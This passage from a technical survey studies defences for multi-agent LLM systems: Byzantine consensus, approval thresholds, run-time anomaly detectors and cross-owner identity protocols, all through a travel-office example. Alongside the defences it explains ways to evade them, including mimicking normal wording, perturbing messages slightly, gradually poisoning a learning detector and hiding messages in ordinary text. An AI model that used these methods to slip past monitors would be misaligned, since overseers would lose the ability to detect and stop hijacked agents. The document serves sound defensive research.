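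With no attacker present, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger model's success rate was 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present and 75.4% when they didn't. A fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest number announced in the first round, would have solved the task every time.

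Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four Byzantine agents among eight honest ones and ran each setup 25 times. Even one attacker greatly reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number, but they often ran out of time. In the travel office, such an attack would delay bookings without redirecting any money. These attackers were weaker than Lamport's traitors because each had to send the same message to everyone.

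Anand and Pappas repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, using fifteen honest agents and a growing number of Byzantine ones, some of which tried to pull the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones. When the honest agents filtered the numbers themselves, they often failed to agree even when n was well above 3f + 1, and longer games did not help. Anand and Pappas then had ordinary software sort the numbers and remove the f highest and the f lowest before each agent saw them, which raised agreement to nearly 100%.

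The filter works because at most f of the numbers are hostile. Any hostile number that is higher than every honest number must be among the f highest, so the software removes it. The same holds for hostile numbers that are lower than every honest one. Everything left lies within the range of the honest numbers. For example, suppose seven web readers report a room's price as 5, 118, 120, 120, 121, 122 and 400 euros. With f = 2, the filter leaves 120, 120 and 121.

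The filter also kept working above the theoretical limit of seven Byzantine agents for fifteen honest ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that above the limit, any method can be defeated by some attacker. The attackers in this experiment had not been told about the filter, and they predictably pushed towards the extremes, where it cuts. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays inside the honest range could evade the filter.

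The filter doesn't need an exact count of the attackers. With f set to 6, the groups agreed in all ten runs whether there were four attackers, two or none, while unfiltered groups agreed in 20%, 30% and 60% of runs, respectively. Chance can strongly affect results in trials this small, but the difference is too large to be explained that way. It suggests that designers should have ordinary code run the agreement procedure and use the models only to supply the values.

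### Voting on written answers

Written answers can't be sorted from highest to lowest as numbers can, so Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, convert them to numbers by scoring them. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question and evaluator agents mark every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. Each evaluator sends its marks to all the others. For each answer, software then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' marks. A minority of extreme marks can shift this point only a limited distance. The system selects the answer with the best result. It has no leader, so an attacker cannot stall the group by repeatedly taking over the leader.

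DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with estimates of 64 and 50 for two leader-based methods, which they didn't run. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or half of the way down the list, and counted how often the answer at that rank was right. The comparison therefore shows only that choosing the top-ranked answer beats choosing a middling one.

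The test of resilience used a single question, with eight honest evaluators and up to seven hostile ones, who gave full marks to a malicious worker and none to the honest workers. The system chose a correct answer until the seventh hostile evaluator joined, and then it chose the malicious one. An honest majority was not enough here because the honest evaluators had disagreed too much. Before the extra attackers joined, one correct answer had a combined score of 55.6 and a wrong one had 83.0. The malicious worker was also easy to spot, because the researchers simulated malicious workers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. A plausible wrong answer would probably have won with fewer hostile evaluators.

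### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to agents that are more confident. With six malicious agents among seven, it achieved 100% accuracy on mathematics and safety questions. This appears to exceed the classical bound, which allows only two malicious agents among seven.

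The "malicious" agents in this experiment were weaker language models with ordinary instructions to answer the question. In one version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. In the version that reached 100%, the honest agent was Llama 3.1 8B and the other six were Llama 3 8B. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger models tended to get right and the weaker ones wrong. In the 100% runs, average accuracy before the agents communicated was 14.29%, or one-seventh, as expected with one correct agent and six incorrect ones. Afterwards all seven were correct, so the six "malicious" agents must have adopted the honest agent's answer, which a real attacker would not have done.

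CP-WBFT also had information that the generals lack. In the successful version, a small classifier read each model's internal activity and estimated whether its answer was right. When CP-WBFT relied instead on the confidence that models stated in words, accuracy on the safety questions did not exceed 43% in any network layout. If agents can recognise a correct answer, a single honest agent may be enough, because the others can check its work and ignore the wrong answers. The theorem applies to agents that can rely only on what the others tell them. It also covers every way a faulty agent might behave, while the experiment tested only one harmless behaviour. The two results are therefore compatible, but the experiment shows only that good models can correct weak ones.

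CP-WBFT had withstood six weak agents, but Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested it against an agent that lies about its confidence. One attacker among seven agents gave bad answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on commonsense questions in a fully connected network, and from 61.9% to zero on a set of competition mathematics problems.

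### Letting the recipient judge

Lee and colleagues replace self-reported confidence with a rule they call Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats the following steps for six rounds:

1. It exchanges answers with its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to F of them, where F is the number of Byzantine neighbours it must withstand.
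4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

If agents discard messages, the network may break into groups that no longer hear from each other. The researchers therefore require a communication graph that is (F + 1)-robust. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If each agent ignores up to F neighbours, robustness falls by at most F, so an (F + 1)-robust graph remains 1-robust and at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust because the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group. This network meets the requirement for F = 3, but sparser graphs can also meet it with fewer messages.

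The table shows how often the majority of honest agents was right in fully connected networks of seven agents. The "Stronger agents alone" column gives the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before any communication, in the runs with the new rule.

| Questions | Attackers | Stronger agents alone | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 100 problems | 1 | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
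| Commonsense, 30 questions | 1 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The new rule does far better than CP-WBFT against this attacker, and the honest agents perform about as well as the stronger ones would alone. But the last row also calls into question whether the agents should communicate at all. The four honest agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, initially got every problem right, so a trustworthy program that counted the seven first answers would have found four correct votes each time and scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion with the attackers lowered the score to 93.3% and used 91 model calls per problem.

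The mathematical guarantee ensures only that a surviving answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The recipient's own model assigns the scores, so a wrong answer that the model scores highly will survive. Each agent also scores all its neighbours' answers in one prompt, so an attacker could put an injection in its answer that tells the model how to score the others. Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their attackers all replayed a weak model's answers, and their questions had definite answers and required no tools. They also point out that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

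### When one input hijacks every agent

All these methods need most of the agents to remain honest, and the chance of that depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of seven agents has a probability of 0.1 of being hijacked. If the hijackings are independent, an attacker controls a majority with probability

35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027

or about 0.27%. If the agents have to agree among themselves without signatures, they can withstand only two hijackings, and the probability of three or more is about 2.6%. But if all seven read the same poisoned page and react to it in the same way, the attacker gets all of them or none, and the probability is 10%. Redundancy has then gained nothing.

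Real agents probably fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the agents behave as one with probability c and independently otherwise, so the chance of losing the majority is 0.1c + 0.0027(1 − c). With c = 0.2, that chance is already about 2.2%, roughly eight times what it would be if the agents were fully independent.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected, because their errors overlap considerably. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.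 A designer who upgrades every agent to a better model may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share that the agents have in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the estimate is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent voters would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared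 with 71.8% for its best member. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which may exaggerate the number of shared mistakes. However, a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar estimate of 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten openly available models are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt wording or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

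These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and failures caused by an attack might be more or less strongly correlated. If hijackings had Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the simple model above, with c set to that value, would give a 4.1% chance of losing the majority, fifteen times the figure for independent hijackings. There is less evidence on attacks themselves. The best emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found against one assistant usually worked on assistants built on other models too. This suggests that using a different model gives little protection against a well-made injection, though it does not show how often one email worked on all of them.

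Diversity still helps somewhat. In the larger collection that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing both a company and an architecture raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 14 percentage points. The correlation between pairs of Kohli's models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Three models with a correlation of 0.16 between every pair would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes, slightly more than all nine of Kohli's models together. Designers would do better to measure how much models' errors overlap on their own tasks, using attacks as well as ordinary questions, than to count brands.

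Designers can also vary what the agents read. If three web readers each get the price from a different site, a review planted on one site reaches only one of them. An ordinary program that extracts the price from a fixed field differs even more from these readers, because it does not follow instructions. The gain disappears if the sites copy reviews from one another or the readers share notes before voting.

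### A vote does not stop the agent with the card

Voting protects the answer that a group gives, but an attacker may not care about the answer. If the payments agent holds the card and can use it alone, the attacker needs to compromise only that agent. A payment can then go through even if six honest agents vote against it. None of the experiments above would reveal this problem, because their agents could only give answers.

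The office can close this gap by making the payment service refuse any order without enough approvals, as in MaMa's designs that separate proposing an action from approving it. Let n agents be able to approve, let f of them be compromised, and let a payment need k approvals. The compromised agents cannot pay on their own if k is at least f + 1. The honest ones can still pay when the others refuse if k is at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if

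n ≥ 2f + 1

A system that requires approval from two of three approvers can therefore withstand one compromised approver. If each approver had an independent 10% chance of being hijacked, the chance of an attacker controlling at least two would be 2.8%. The approvers must also check the payment against a source independent of the planner, such as the order the customer confirmed, because a false summary from the planner could fool all three. Checking the order lets them catch a change of payee, and one of the three can be a short program that compares the payment with the order.

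Approval works for actions that must pass through a single point, such as a payment service. Leaks are harder to control, because an agent that knows a passport number can hide it in any message it is allowed to send. Redundancy can make leaks more likely. If seven agents each hold the number so that they can check one another's work, and each has an independent 10% chance of being hijacked, the attacker gets it with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, compared with 10% if only one agent holds it. The office could have several agents check the price, the dates and the payee, and give the passport number only to the agent that books the room.

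## The case for detecting and isolating attacks as they happen

Requiring approvals protects the travel office's payments, but it doesn't stop a hijacked booking agent from putting a passport number in an ordinary message to a hotel. Stopping that leak requires noticing that the agent is behaving oddly and cutting it off. Advocates of run-time detection argue that this can work even against unknown attacks, because an attack must change what an agent writes or does to cause harm. A detector that has learned what normal work looks like can look for that change without a list of attacks.

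### Turning a system into a graph

Most of these detectors work on the agent graph, the map of which agents can message which. They attach a description of what each agent has just written or done to its node in the graph, then look for nodes that don't fit.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for anomalies in single agents, in the links between them and along whole paths. Checking whole paths matters because each step of an attack can look harmless on its own. *AegisMCP* (2025), a paper on agents that control household devices, warns that a series of legitimate tool calls can leak data or unlock a door at night. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to detect such an attack.

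### BlindGuard: learning from normal behaviour only

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It works after the agents have replied and before their replies reach the others:

1. A language encoder turns each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers. Replies with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. For each agent i, software joins the agent's own vector to the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole system. A small neural network condenses these into one vector, zᵢ.
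3. Software computes an anomaly score from the cosine similarity between agents, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

 sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

4. Software cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores, and the others continue without them.

Suppose three of four agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the fourth. Each agent also has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the three score −0.775 and the fourth scores −0.475. BlindGuard cuts off the fourth agent first because it has the highest score.

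The neural network trains on records of normal work. To give it something to contrast with them, Miao and colleagues make artificial anomalies by adding noise to the vectors of a few randomly chosen agents:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖u

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction, and α is the strength of the noise, set to 0.8. Training pulls the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the corrupted ones away. Because the noise is added directly to the vectors, nobody has to write hostile text.

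In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the similarity between the original and corrupted vectors is about 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. Miao and colleagues argue that their artificial anomalies reflect how real attacks shift meaning, but the formula favours no direction over any other. They also found that subtle anomalies are poor training data. With α = 0.03, a compromised agent outscored an honest one only 52.4% of the time in one prompt injection test, barely better than guessing.

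In the main tests, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and three of them were compromised. The researchers connected them in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. For comparison, they used G-Safeguard, an earlier graph detector that trains on labelled attacks. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, after three rounds of messages, averaged over the four layouts.

| Attack | No defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
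|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 41.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 37.6 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 11.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Misuse of tools | 44.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| False documents in memory | 22.8 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| False memories, commonsense questions | 24.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

BlindGuard cut the average attack success rate from 30.5% to 14.3%. G-Safeguard cut it to 9.8% and did better in every row, as expected, because it was trained on attacks of the same type. The gap was wider with Qwen3-8B, a weaker model. With that model in the random network, prompt injection on commonsense questions succeeded 75.3% of the time without a defence, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard.

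BlindGuard overtook G-Safeguard when the attack was new. Miao and colleagues prepared both detectors on the prompt injection data and tested them on false memories. The chance that G-Safeguard rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one fell to about 61%, from 95% when it had trained on the same type of attack. On average, 14.9% of attacks got past G-Safeguard and 9.4% got past BlindGuard, although the two tied in the random network. This is the best evidence for training on normal behaviour alone, but it covers only one change of attack type.

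BlindGuard's tests also relied on knowing how many agents were compromised, which a real defender wouldn't know. There were three, so BlindGuard was set to isolate the three highest-scoring agents every time. In a more realistic version, it isolated every agent above a fixed score. The success rate of prompt injection on commonsense questions barely changed, but that of false-memory attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.1% on average, and from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star network.

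### What isolation does to the task

Isolating agents seems to do little harm in these experiments. With no attack under way, BlindGuard never lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by more than 1.7 percentage points. But all the agents were answering the same question, so the others could still answer it when some were isolated. The travel office has no spare agents. If a detector isolates the payments agent, nobody can pay, and if it isolates the planner, which sits at the centre of the star, all work stops.

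Miao and colleagues describe such a case, in which BlindGuard flagged an honest agent at the centre of a star network and cut its links. They point out that this at least kept a wrong answer from spreading, which is true in a quiz. In the travel office, an attacker could cause the same mistake on purpose by planting a review that made the web reader write nonsense. The defence would then isolate the web reader, and the office could no longer search for hotels.

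Some defences use a milder remedy. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attacking agents from the agents they have misled. It replaces the attackers and has a language model rewrite the misled agents' replies to remove only the harmful content. This preserves more of the work, but the rewriting model has to read the hostile text and could be misled by it too.

### SAIGuard: testing a message before delivery

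BlindGuard acts only after an agent has replied. If the agent has already sent a passport number to a stranger, cutting its links will not undo the leak. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each message before its recipient reads it.

Their software adds the message's vector to the recipient's node in a copy of the graph. A neural network then updates every node from its neighbours twice, as a rough substitute for two rounds of conversation, and combines the nodes into one vector for the whole system. This simulation estimates how far the message's influence would spread, but it doesn't predict what the agents would write because it runs no language model.

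A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the simulated states. It does this well for states like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones. SAIGuard flags the message if the error for any agent, or for the whole system, exceeds

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the errors in normal runs from their median. Medians keep a few strange but harmless runs from raising the threshold. The software then blocks a flagged message that came from outside. If someone altered a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again, so both agents stay connected.

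Shi and colleagues check the whole system because of a small experiment with six agents. After a tool attack on one of them, no agent's state moved by more than 3.0%, but the combined state moved by 51.8%.

The main tests used eight agents, three attacks per run, the same four layouts and, unless noted, GPT-4o-mini. They included XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which scores agents by how far their sentences and individual words stray from the conversation's theme. All figures are percentages, and the first four columns of figures are attack success rates.

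| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory poisoning | Messages altered in transit | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 63.8 |
| BlindGuard | 12.5 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 76.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 79.5 |
| XG-Guard | 9.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 89.8 |

SAIGuard's lead comes mostly from its results against memory poisoning and tool attacks. Against prompt injection, it is barely ahead of XG-Guard. Results with DeepSeek and Qwen models were similar, and SAIGuard kept its lead in systems of up to 80 agents.

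Part of the gain may come from the remedy rather than better detection. When SAIGuard caught a malicious prompt, the experimental software replaced it with a harmless one. The travel office could discard a hostile review, but it would have no clean version to use instead. The attacks also followed earlier benchmarks, and none was tuned to evade SAIGuard.

### When most alarms are false

In the memory poisoning tests, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the malicious messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious. The 98.4% figure depends heavily on how common attacks are, and the tests had three attacks among eight agents, far more than an ordinary office would see.

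Suppose the travel office handles 10,000 messages, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others:

- Real attacks caught: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only 9.5 of about 209 alarms, or 4.5%, are correct. Someone who investigates them all will check 21 harmless messages for each malicious one and may stop looking carefully long before the end.

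Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. If three-eighths of the messages in SAIGuard's test were malicious, as the set-up suggests, its false alarm rate was about 1%. With the same accuracy and one malicious message in a thousand, about 9% of its alarms would be real.

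A second detector, equally good and fully independent, could check whatever the first one flags. About nine real attacks and four false alarms would remain flagged. But two detectors that look for unusual wording will tend to flag the same harmless oddities. The second check would work better if it used different information, such as the order the customer confirmed.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Asking an agent to rewrite 200 harmless messages causes little disruption, while isolating an agent 200 times would ruin the service. The office could therefore ask for a rewrite after any alarm, and isolate an agent only when the evidence is stronger or the agent is about to do something irreversible.

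### An attacker who behaves normally

The base-rate example assumes that 95% of attacks look unusual, but an attacker can try to make them look ordinary. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) tested injections that imitated the vocabulary and sources of authority of the documents containing them. Detection fell from 93.8% to 9.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 100% to 55.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier used in practice, detected none of the imitations.

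Pai's detectors read text and do not use a graph, so these figures do not transfer directly to BlindGuard or SAIGuard. An attack in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) is more relevant to them. It makes small changes to the messages between agents over several rounds, keeping each message's vector close to the original. BlindGuard judges agents by such vectors, so changes this small would be hard for it to detect. In one physics question, the attack altered key quantities in two rounds and then stopped, but the agents passed the errors on and eventually agreed on a wrong answer.

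Miao and colleagues tested one attack designed to evade BlindGuard. They gave the compromised agents the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for a wrong one. On average, 22.8% of these attacks succeeded, slightly fewer than the 24.9% for ordinary prompt injection. In another test, one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to distract the detector from the other compromised agents. BlindGuard did slightly better than G-Safeguard against this decoy.

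These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Miao and colleagues do not report how often the imitation attack succeeded without a defence, and a wrong answer may be less convincing when it borrows the reasoning for the right one. They also used a fixed attack, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep revising it against the detector's scores. They concede that attacks which stay close enough to normal behaviour may escape detection. In one example, the agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed some malicious agents because they only added plausible remarks on the subject, and it flagged some honest agents for reasoning in a different style.

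Advocates of detection can reply that having to look normal restricts the attacker. An attacker who wants the whole customer list must get an agent to do something it rarely does, such as sending a very long message to a new address. The attacker could instead leak one name at a time, but that takes longer and gives more evidence to a detector that follows paths over time.

The case for detection is much weaker when the harm looks like everyday work. The office makes payments all day, and two orders that differ by one digit in the account number have almost the same vector. XG-Guard's word-level scores might help, but comparing the number with the confirmed order is simpler and more certain. Agents may also be able to hide messages in text that no observer can tell from ordinary text. Detection therefore narrows the attacker's choices without limiting how much damage an attack can do.

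### OpenEvoShield: a detector that keeps learning

Normal behaviour also changes. If the office gives its booking agent a tool for train tickets, a detector trained before the change may flag every train booking as an attack. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a detector that updates after each round of work.

OpenEvoShield learns about attacks and normal behaviour at different speeds. Three classifiers learn to recognise attacks at a fast rate, with a penalty for changing the settings that mattered most for recognising earlier ones. Separately, the system represents each round of work as a point and keeps a boundary that encloses 95% of past normal points. The centre of that boundary, μ, moves slowly towards each new point z:

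new μ = (1 − α)μ + αz

The basic rate α is 0.0001, a tenth of the rate for attacks, and both rates rise when behaviour changes sharply. Another component labels an attack "unknown" if it resembles none of the known types.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system over 100 rounds with agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. Attacks and normal behaviour stayed stable for the first 30 rounds. Over the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour drifted. In the last 30 rounds, attacks came from four categories that were new to the detector. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for prompt injection on commonsense questions.

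| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| INFA-Guard, never updated | 23.3 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| INFA-Guard, updated at a single rate | 22.5 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.5 |

The detector that stopped learning lost most of its effectiveness by the end. OpenEvoShield held tool attacks to 8.5% and memory poisoning to 13.0% in the last phase. It detected 61.8% of attacks from new categories, compared with 3.1% for the fixed version of INFA-Guard and 19.3% for the updated one. It did best when the attacker flooded the agents' memory (71.5%) and worst with attacks borrowed from another kind of task (52.2%), which resemble normal reasoning. Results were similar whether the agents were connected in chains, trees, stars or random networks.

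The share of honest agents that OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged rose from 3.5% to 4.8%. At the higher rate, if errors on different agents are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of the travel office's four agents in about 18% of rounds. Removing the "unknown" label lowered false alarms in the last phase to 3.5%, but the system then detected none of the new categories.

These results need independent confirmation. The tables have no error bars, and the paper's reproducibility checklist describes a system with a different name. INFA-Guard's figures for the first 30 rounds come from its own paper, which used other models. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

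### Teaching a detector that attacks are normal

If a detector keeps learning, attackers can send slightly unusual messages, wait until it classifies them as normal, and then send slightly more unusual ones.

A simple model shows how long this might take. Behaviour is a point on a line, with the normal average at 0, the boundary 1 unit above the average, and a damaging attack at 3. If the attacker stays just inside the boundary in every round, each round moves the average, and the boundary with it, by α. The attack counts as normal once the average reaches 2, which takes 2/α rounds. That is 20,000 rounds at OpenEvoShield's slow rate of 0.0001, and would be 2,000 at its fast rate of 0.001.

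Honest work makes the attacker's job harder because it pulls the average back. If the attacker influences a share s of the rounds and the rest stay at 0, the average stops moving when the two effects cancel:

s × 1 = (1 − s) × μ, so μ = s/(1 − s)

The attacker would have to influence two-thirds of all rounds to reach 2. With a tenth of them, the attacker could move the average by at most about 0.11. A slow detector that receives plenty of honest traffic is therefore fairly hard to poison in this way.

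OpenEvoShield is probably easier to poison than the model implies. Its boundary widens as behaviour becomes more varied, and its learning rate rises when behaviour looks unusual. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, honest agents received two new tools just as a memory attack began, and the slow learning rate nearly quadrupled. The system handled both changes well and kept false alarms below 4.2%, but that attack was sudden, and the researchers report no test of gradual poisoning. The published procedure also moves the boundary before deciding whether the round contains an attack, although the paper describes the boundary as based on normal rounds.

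The classifiers are protected in a different way. They learn from the true label of each round, so an attacker cannot train them to treat an attack as normal as long as someone labels it correctly. The researchers knew the labels in their experiments, but nobody in the travel office will label 10,000 messages by hand. If the office uses the detector's own verdicts as labels, the classifiers will learn from every missed attack as an example of normal behaviour.

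*GRAD* (2026) offers a partial answer. Its detector also keeps learning, but the software saves a frozen copy at each stage and chooses one to judge each new case. Poisoned data cannot change a copy made before it arrived. The attacker can still succeed if the software chooses a later, poisoned copy, and the older copies may raise false alarms about tools that the office has added since. The office could also test every update on a fixed collection of old attacks and reject any update that makes the detector miss more of them. This test would catch an update that loosens the boundary generally, but not one that loosens it only for a kind of attack missing from the collection.

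## The case for building trust between agents of different owners

When the travel office's booking agent writes to a hotel, the hotel's agent may reply. The office can restrict and monitor its own agents, but it cannot inspect the hotel's software or choose its safeguards. Most existing defences assume that one organisation sets the rules for every agent. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue that these defences often fail when agents of different owners interact. Security must then come from rules for how the agents interact, including what each side has to prove before the other acts and what it loses by breaking a promise.

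The British research funding agency ARIA has built a programme around this idea. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) proposes infrastructure that lets agents make contracts with each other securely and without intermediaries. ARIA believes this work can begin now, even with agents that are neither very capable nor faithful to their users. Whether that is realistic depends on how much the infrastructure's rules can guarantee about an agent that might do anything. For a single hotel booking, the rules have to establish which agent is speaking, whom it represents, what it is authorised to do, and what anyone can check afterwards.

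### Who is speaking

Suppose the booking agent finds a Lisbon hotel through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents to communicate. The hotel publishes an agent card, a file that lists what its agent can do, where to send requests and which credentials to present. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone publishes a copy of a trusted card and changes only the address. If the booking agent used the copy, it would send the customer's details to the attacker.

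A digital signature can expose the change:

1. The hotel's software puts the card into a standard form, so that cards with the same content are identical character for character.
2. It computes a signature from this text and a private key that only the hotel holds.
3. The booking agent's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the content.

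A2A specifies these steps but also allows unsigned cards. According to the documentation of AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it on through a registry. An encrypted web connection protects the card only while it travels between two computers.

The office still has to know whose key it is. A card can name the web address that holds the public key, so an impostor can point a fake card to its own key and give it a valid signature. To catch the impostor, the office needs an independent way to link the key to the hotel, such as the hotel's known web domain or a certificate from someone the office trusts.

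AGNTCY, an open-source project, offers certificates of this kind, called agent badges. It can derive an agent's identifier from the login system the agent's company already uses, and other companies can check the badge even if they have no earlier relationship with that company. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) acknowledges that a badge shows only where an agent comes from, and that trusting the badge's issuer is a separate decision.

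The hotel also needs to know who is calling. Companies commonly register each agent with each partner in advance, so an office with three booking agents and 100 partner hotels would need 300 registrations. A draft internet standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, lets an agent identify itself by a web address where its owner publishes its public keys. This is now the preferred method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). The method makes the advance registrations unnecessary, but the hotel has to trust that the office still controls its domain and keys.

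### For whom, and with what authority

A delegated credential can show the hotel that a customer wants the room, which the hotel cannot infer from knowing that the booking agent belongs to the office. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for such credentials, an authorisation server issues a token that specifies what its holder may do, which service it is for and when it expires.

AGNTCY sketches a more detailed credential for a single task. It lists the person who gave the authority, the chain of agents acting for that person, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. For the Lisbon trip, it might permit one reservation at one hotel for up to 450 euros within the next ten minutes. The credential is tied to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

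Each agent that passes authority on should be able to narrow it but never widen it. If P₀ is what the customer permits, P₁ what the office passes to the booking agent and P₂ what the booking agent passes to the hotel's agent, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

The customer might let the booking agent spend up to 450 euros, and the booking agent might let the hotel's agent charge up to 420. The hotel's agent could then charge 400 but not 430.

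The office may also need to revoke a credential. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the hotel checks with the issuer every time the credential is used, but then no bookings can go through while the issuer is offline. Without that check, the credential works until it expires. If the office discovers a hijacking three minutes after a ten-minute credential is issued, the attacker can still misuse it for another seven.

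AGNTCY's current software does not issue such credentials. It enforces what AGNTCY calls standing authority, in which administrators list the tools an agent may call and the calls that need human approval. These permissions apply to all the agent's jobs, so a booking agent that may reserve rooms can also reserve a room that nobody requested.

### What the two main protocols settle

An agent uses MCP to reach a tool, such as a hotel's reservation system, and A2A to communicate with another agent. The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, so any gap in the protocol affects many systems.

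MCP leaves much open, and even authorisation is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules based on OAuth for servers that support authorisation. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. A dishonest restaurant tool therefore cannot use the office's token at the hotel, provided the hotel's server checks that the token was issued for it.

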